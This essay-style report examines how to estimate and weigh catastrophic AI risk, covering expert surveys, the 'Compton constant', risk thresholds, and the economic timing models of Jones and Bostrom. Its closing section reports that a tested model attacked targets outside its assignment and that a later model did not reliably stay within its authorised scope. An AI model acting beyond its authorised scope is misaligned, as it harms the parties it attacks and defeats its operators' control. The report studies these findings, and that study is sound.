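The underwriters would need to know how often each kind of event happens and what it costs on average. If a kind of attack happened once in 1,000 years and cost $50 billion, the expected loss would be $50 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues think the process would also restrain excessive fear, because a vague threat can seem likely until someone has to describe each step. They want the writers and underwriters to work independently, which should make it harder for people to raise the estimated probability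 of a story just because they wrote it.

But insurers in the Atlanta exercise had to estimate their losses if the bomb went off, not the chance that it would. Insurers know what buildings are worth and how many people work in them, which would help them estimate the damage from an AI catastrophe but not how often one will happen. An insurer's own losses also leave out people and property it doesn't cover, so the underwriters would have to count all deaths for their estimates to be useful here.

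Detailed scenarios can also mislead. The chance of a bomb at that exact corner and hour is close to zero, but assessors need the total chance of all similar attacks. The process seems better at finding missing scenarios than at measuring their probability. Carpenter and colleagues accept that it can't remove the deepest uncertainty.

### Asking experts

Researchers can also estimate the risk by surveying experts instead of building a model. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 percent. Others were asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so its probability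 should not be higher. Either the two groups differed by chance or the mention of lost control made the danger easier to imagine.

The estimate also depends on the choice of average. The mean answer to the first question was about 16 percent, three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures from a tournament in 2022. AI specialists gave a median chance of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, gave 0.38 percent. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates did not move much closer. This eightfold gap is small next to the 40-million-fold disagreement over bird flu research, though closer agreement does not mean the estimates are accurate.

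Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so the only evidence of forecasters' accuracy comes from easier questions. Before the results of Hong and colleagues' trial came out, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 12 percent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. The first prediction was nearly twice the true figure, and the second was five times the true figure.

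In the 2022 tournament, forecasters made the opposite error. Both groups expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad much later than 2025, when it did so. Forecasters underestimated what AI could do on written problems and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory, so no simple correction would fix both mistakes.

Better procedures may reduce some of the errors. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi technique, a structured way to collect and combine experts' forecasts. It can be done anonymously, which should make it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Anterola and colleagues want panels on biological weapons to include people who understand the weapons and the defences, as well as people who can interpret a model's test scores. They also suggest training the experts to judge their own uncertainty.

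### The Compton constant

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the danger before they release a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he made this calculation himself and got a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. In PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he says companies should calculate "the probability that we will lose control over it", which he calls the Compton constant. He hopes that a calculation agreed on by several companies would create political pressure for safety measures.

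The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 some of his colleagues feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to Science Musings (1992), Compton wrote that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk this. Robert Oppenheimer asked Hans Bethe and others to check the physics, and their new calculations indicated that igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

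The project later tested the first bomb at Trinity in 1945. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, the historian James Hershberg says the scientists had put the odds of igniting the atmosphere at 3 in 10 million and decided that this was acceptable. dev.ua gives Compton's figure as slightly less than one in 3 million, which is equivalent. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, those odds amount to roughly 700 expected deaths.

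It is hard to see how the physicists could have got odds of 3 in 10 million from a calculation that showed the disaster was impossible. The figure may reflect their doubt about their own work. If so, it was a judgment and is a poor example of a probability derived from physics.

The AI calculation has an even weaker basis. Bethe could compare the heat a fireball would produce with the heat it would lose, using physics he could check. No established theory describes how an AI more capable than its makers would behave, so two careful teams could get very different Compton constants from different assumptions. A company that had to publish its constant would still have to state those assumptions, which outsiders could then challenge, and this seems a better reason for the exercise than the number itself.

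Tegmark's 90 percent and Toby Ord's 10 percent, which Shulman and Thornley use, are not directly comparable. Tegmark's figure applies if someone builds a highly advanced AI, while Ord's covers the next hundred years and includes the chance that nobody builds one. For the same disaster, the two figures would be consistent only if the chance of building such an AI were about 11 percent. The two men probably disagree about the danger, but the percentages alone don't show by how much. They may also refer to different outcomes, since people could lose control of an AI without everyone dying.

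### Proposed limits

Several industries set a maximum probability for a disaster. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that AI companies do the same. For example, a company could require that its model not raise the chance of a given amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. The company would then work out which capabilities would break that limit and use those as its thresholds for everyday decisions.

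Like a capability threshold, a risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to excuse the risk later. It also lets the company treat different dangers consistently, because it can measure the risks of a cyberattack and an epidemic in the same unit, expected deaths. With capability thresholds alone, a company might accept a hundred times more risk from one than from the other without noticing.

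AI regulators have no obvious risk limit to copy from other industries. US aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. They think AI's benefits may differ so much from those of other industries that regulators need a new cost-benefit analysis, although most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from elsewhere.

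The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to enforce a limit. Suppose a regulator allowed each AI model to add 100 expected deaths a year. In the invented misuse model, the middle estimate of 10 would pass, but the average of several thousand would fail. The developer and its critics could reach opposite conclusions from the same inputs, and the developer would have a strong reason to choose the lower figure.

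Koessler and colleagues accept most of this. They recommend that, until the estimates improve, risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. This resembles the rule that refers riskier space launches to the White House. It is a sensible use for a rough estimate because a false alarm leads to a review rather than a cancelled product.

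Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reported that developers still usually relied on capability thresholds rather than limits of this kind. Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the companies' thresholds into common numbers, with mixed results. For cyberattacks, they used a reference point of $1 billion of added harm a year. Under their assumptions, the harm from public access to the most advanced models exceeds this amount even at the low end of their range for global damage. The harm from access for vetted customers could be above or below it, depending on the inputs. A numerical limit may therefore be usable for deciding on public access but not on access for vetted customers.

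For biological weapons, they concluded that no defensible limit can be set yet. They suggested one for later use, which AI would reach if experts' estimates, combined by computer, showed a doubling of an attacker's chance of success at the 90th percentile. Using that percentile would prevent a developer from passing by quoting its middle estimate. The increase would also have to come mainly from help with the difficult physical stages, for which those estimates do not yet exist.

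Regulators could check a company's figures by making their own, but each side has only part of the information the misuse model needs. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them. Governments have intelligence about how many people want to carry out an attack and what resources those people have.

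## Weighing the release of an advanced AI model

If companies and governments pooled what they know about a model's dangers, they would still have only part of the information needed to decide whether to release it. They would also need to know what people would lose if the company withheld the model, and whether the danger would then disappear or come from someone else's model.

### Five options

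A company that has finished training a model can release it in full, block some functions, limit access to selected users, delay the release, or keep the model to itself.

| Option | Benefits forgone | Risk removed | Risk moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | None | None | None directly, though rivals may hurry to catch up |
| Some functions blocked | Honest work that resembles misuse, such as some vaccine research | Misuse by people who can't get past the filters | Attackers may switch to a model without filters |
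| Selected users only | Whatever everyone else would have done with the model | Misuse by strangers, but not by insiders or thieves | People who are refused may go to a competitor |
| Delay | The benefits that would have come during the delay | Whatever the extra safety work achieves | A less careful developer may take the lead |
| No release | Everything outsiders would have gained | Misuse by customers, but not theft or accidents inside the company | Customers and attackers may both use other models |

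The last column is the hardest to fill in. Suppose a company's filters stop 100 people a year from getting help with a weapon, but 60 of them find the same help in a competitor's model. The company will record 100 blocked attempts, but the filters will have removed only 40 percent of the risk they seem to remove.

Restrictions on a capability tend to become less effective over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, an economic model from the research organisation RAND, starts from the observation that reproducing a capability usually gets cheaper once a leading developer has demonstrated it. Hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more people have a reason to acquire the capability. If the cost halved every year, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in five years. A restriction therefore mostly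 gains time. Five years could be enough to stockpile vaccines or repair vulnerable software, if someone does the work.

The options also differ in how easily a company can reverse them. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. This favours starting with limited access and widening it later, even if the company expects to release the model fully eventually.

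### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, studies an extreme version of this choice. It asks how much risk people would accept if AI raised economic growth to 10 percent a year but brought a one-time risk of killing everyone, a question Jones restates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Incomes grow tenfold in about 24 years at 10 percent growth, compared with 116 years at 2 percent.

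The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a version in which a planner decides how long to run the AI, with the same chance of extinction each year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he writes that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value.

Economists use a number, θ, to measure how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person consumes more. If the person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them at θ = 1, a quarter as much at θ = 2, and an eighth as much at θ = 3.

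A simplified one-time gamble shows why this matters so much. Jones uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that makes a year of life worth about 4.5 times what an average American consumes in a year. If G is the value of the extra consumption in the same units, then

highest acceptable risk = 1 − 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + G)

If AI multiplies consumption by c, then G is ln c at θ = 1, 1 − 1/c at θ = 2, and (1 − 1/c²)/2 at θ = 3.

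| Consumption rises | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 13% | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 34% | 17% | 10% |
| 100 times | 51% | 18% | 10% |

At θ = 1, more wealth always justifies more risk, but at θ = 2, even infinite wealth would not justify a risk above 18 percent. This is because someone who already has plenty gains little from more and could still lose everything.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because an extra year of life does not lose value the way an extra car does. If AI also doubled everyone's lifespan, the acceptable risk at θ = 3 with a tenfold rise in consumption would rise from 10 percent to 55 percent. In his 2024 paper, Jones calls it a surprising finding that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

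The simplified gamble favors AI by assuming that people get all the gains at once, that nobody would get richer without AI, and that everyone shares the gains equally. Someone whose income and health would stay the same should accept no risk. The gamble also treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths, with no further loss from the end of humanity.

### What to spend on making AI safer

Jones's 2025 paper takes it for granted that companies will develop advanced AI, and asks how much to spend on reducing the danger. The basic calculation is short. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth

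$10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000 a person

That is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. But people would be paying to protect perhaps 40 years of life, so they could spread the cost. Over 10 to 20 years, it would take roughly 5 to 10 percent of income. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he concedes there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that "you don't have to believe the probability is 90%" to want action.

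The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which no budget is likely to do. Jones therefore built a model in which money removes part of it:

remaining risk = unavoidable risk + avoidable risk × (1 − ξ)ⁿ

Here n is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that one year's GDP would remove. In his main case the risk is 1 percent, half of it is avoidable, ξ is one half, and the danger arrives in ten years. He sets θ at 2, discounts the future at 1 percent a year and puts no value on future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

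Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a risk from 0 to 2 percent and a VSL from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of runs and zero in a third of runs, usually because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. When he allowed the risk to be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

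These results seem much too high, apparently because of a mistake over units. The model includes the reduction in risk from ten years of spending but seems to include the cost of only one year. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs each person 1.58 years' income, or about $88,000 at the paper's figure for yearly consumption. That spending lowers the person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million.

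Counting the cost in every year changes most of the answers:

| Case | Jones's result, share of GDP per year | With ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of avoidable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| One future generation counts, as large as today's population | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | Not reported | 8.3% |

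The simulations use the same formula, so their averages should fall too. But a 5 percent risk, the median answer to one question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would still justify enormous spending.

The zeros also depend on an assumption that seems wrong for small budgets. In the model, the first dollar is only slightly more effective than later ones, but in practice people can start with the cheapest and best measures. At a VSL of $10 million, a ten-year US programme costing $10 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut Americans' risk of death by 0.003 percentage points. Spending 1 percent of GDP each year over the same period would have to cut that risk by about 0.085 points. Jones's general point, that a small risk can justify a lot of spending, still holds if the first measures are effective enough.

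### When to launch

Bostrom thinks that comparing AI with Russian roulette is misleading, because people who don't play are dying anyway. He prefers the example of a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second figure is how long people would live, on average, if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching immediately increases life expectancy when

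(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. With so long a life at stake, the average can favour a gamble that would almost certainly leave nobody alive. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, but some people die while they wait. His assumptions imply that waiting stops being worthwhile when

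r × P = m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

where P is the remaining risk, r is the share of it that research removes each year, and m₀ and m₁ are people's yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. With m₀ at one in 40 and r at 10 percent, they should launch once the risk falls to about 19 percent. If research removed half the risk each year, they should wait until it was below 5 percent.

Bostrom's mortality rate of one in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, overstates the harm of waiting. He says 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people. The 2.5 percent rate gives the right average lifespan but more than triples the number of deaths during a short delay. At the actual death rate, with r still at 10 percent, people should wait until the risk fell to about 6 percent. The difference would shrink over a long delay, since people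 now alive are getting older.

In Bostrom's analysis, discounting the future usually lengthens the best delay, because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life, but it can shorten the delay if life after the launch is much better than life now. People who dislike gambling with their lifespan should prefer a longer wait. Old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people, so giving extra weight to the worst-off tends to shorten the wait.

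In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers have the finished system to study. This part of the paper is the most relevant to a company with a new model, but the plan depends on safety research speeding up at that point.

He also argues that a company should follow a policy that responds to test results instead of fixing a date. In his model, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20 percent of the time. It would pass five tests in a row 33 percent of the time, while a system with a 10 percent chance would do so 59 percent of the time. Five passes therefore do little to show which of the two systems the company has, though they would almost rule out a system with a 95 percent chance of catastrophe.

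Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic expected people to quote its surgery comparison in support of speed, despite any qualifications. The reply was that the paper considers only one moral view, which may be part of a better one. That is a fair way to study the problem, but it isn't enough to decide when to launch, and Bostrom says the paper doesn't by itself imply any policy.

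### What a year's delay has to achieve

Break-even analysis is less ambitious, since it asks only how much good a delay would have to do. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year. Delaying it for a year costs those lives, and extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, so the delay pays for itself if it cuts the chance of extinction by

1,000,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.00012

or about 0.012 percentage points. If the risk is 1 percent, the year's work has to remove about an eightieth of it, which seems achievable. If the risk is only one in 10,000, removing all of it would not be enough.

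The cut in risk needed to justify a delay is proportional to the model's benefits. A delay must cut the risk by 0.0012 percentage points if the model would save 100,000 lives a year, and by 0.76 percentage points if it would prevent every death in the world. For most releases the benefits are probably much closer to the low end, because a new model is usually a modest improvement on existing ones and medical discoveries take years to reach patients.

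Counting future generations lowers the threshold. If extinction also prevented the lives of as many future people as are alive today, and those lives counted equally, the delay would need to cut the risk by 0.006 points. With a thousand times as many future people, a cut of 0.000012 points would be enough. As the number grows, almost any delay meets the threshold, which is why Shulman and Thornley object to basing policy on future generations.

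A competitor can push the threshold up. If one company waits and an equally risky rival releases the same kind of model on time, the delay buys almost no safety, but it also costs hardly any lives, because people get the benefits from the rival. The bad case is a rival that takes the lead and is more dangerous. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of this, and the rival's model has a chance of causing extinction that is 0.1 points higher. The company's own work during the delay, when it does keep the lead, would then have to cut the risk by

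0.012 + (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.037 points

about three times as much as before.

If every company reasons this way, none will wait. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, models the policy debate about this race mathematically. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. An agreement that held would bring the required cut back to 0.012 points.

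Safety research can also encourage companies to take risks. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger, since some developers could launch a safer model sooner.

Pauses can go wrong in other ways. Bostrom warns that the work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Computers might keep improving during a pause, and AI might then advance in a sudden, more dangerous jump. A pause that came too early and seemed pointless could also make people less willing to accept one later.

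Most AI disasters would fall far short of extinction, and a delay that leads to a million deaths is much harder to justify by the need to prevent them. For an attack that would kill 10 million people, the delay would have to lower its probability by 10 percentage points to offset those deaths. A RAND study published in October 2025, apparently *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* by Jackson and Frelinger, covers disasters ranging from industrial accidents through events on the scale of September 11 to extinction. According to *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, a page listing RAND's work on that subject, the study considers "what must be true" for prevention, mitigation and response to be worth their costs.

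The same reasoning gives very different thresholds for different disasters. At a VSL of $10 million, an AI attack that killed 3,000 people would cost $30 billion in lives, so a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would have to prevent one such attack every 30 years to break even. An equally expensive safeguard against a disaster that killed every American would have to lower the yearly chance of that disaster by only one in 3.3 million. A calculation can easily show a reduction that small, but no amount of experience could confirm that the safeguard had achieved it.

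Preparation avoids part of the problem with competitors, because it protects people regardless of whose model causes the damage. In a later paper for RAND, Jackson recommends that power and communications networks stay able to run without AI, and that data centres be able to shut off one harmful system without cutting off everyone else. But he notes that preparation has a similar collective problem, because a firm may not bother to protect itself if harm can still spread to it from a connected firm that has not done so.

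### Three decisions in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so that it could block functions to different degrees instead of choosing one level for everyone. In the system card (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's reasons concerned health, but they described what the model could do rather than how likely an attack was.

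In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios (September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. OpenAI said it planned to widen access later.

The UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with the cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web (September 2026), the model carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. Calculating expected harm from these simulation results would require an estimate of how often people would use the model in similar conditions and what the attacks would damage. The institute reported the results on September 28,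 more than three weeks after the rollout began.

That same day, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (September 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving the release protects customers, but if staff keep using the model inside OpenAI, it could still act without authorisation there.

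OpenAI based both decisions on cyber capability or unauthorised conduct, not on a health estimate. But a cyberattack can kill people, for example by shutting down hospitals, so an assessment could include those deaths. It would also have to include what hospitals lose if they can't use Astra's full cyber functions to find their own weaknesses. The benefits forgone are probably smaller for GPT-6.1, since customers can still use GPT-6 Astra.

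The stated reasons for all three decisions concern capability or behaviour, and none includes a probability of mass harm. The decisions may all have been right. A model that can't be relied on to follow its instructions is a good candidate for delay even if nobody can estimate how many people it might hurt. But without a common measure such as expected deaths, outsiders can't easily compare the three decisions.

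### Whether to do the sums

A formal cost-benefit analysis would put the benefits and dangers of a release in the same document. Readers rarely see them weighed against each other, because safety frameworks concentrate on harm and company announcements on benefits. An analysis would also show that people can die because a release is delayed. A company confident that its model will have enormous benefits should be able to say roughly what they are.

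Outsiders can also find mistakes in a published calculation, like the apparent one in Jones's model, but people may trust a precise number before anyone checks it.

The harder problem is that people can do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree. In the simplified gamble, reasonable choices of θ move the acceptable risk of extinction from 10 percent to 51 percent, and decisions about future people can change the break-even point for a delay by a factor of a thousand. Better tests of AI models won't settle which θ to use or how to treat future people.

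*Dynamic Benefit-Cost Analysis for Uncertain Futures* (Dudley, Pérez and colleagues, 2019) lists features that make a policy problem hard to analyse, including irreversible change, worldwide effects, long time horizons and a chance of catastrophe that may be unknowable. The release of a very advanced model could have all of these features.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that governments have not agreed on how much risk from AI to tolerate, and argues that acceptable levels of harm to human life need democratic deliberation. A company that did its own analysis would be choosing those levels for everyone. It also earns money from a release but would bear only a fraction of the damage if everyone died. Jones mentions a tax on AI chips to fund safety research as one possible response to this imbalance.

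A break-even analysis by someone other than the developer would keep most of the advantages. For a release like GPT-6 Astra, a regulator could publish the benefits the company expects, the harm that would outweigh them, and how likely that harm would have to be to justify a restriction or a delay. The regulator would still have to choose how to count future people, but it could report the result under both approaches. If the threshold were one in a million and the institute's testers could not rule out a probability of one in a thousand, the company would struggle to defend a full release.
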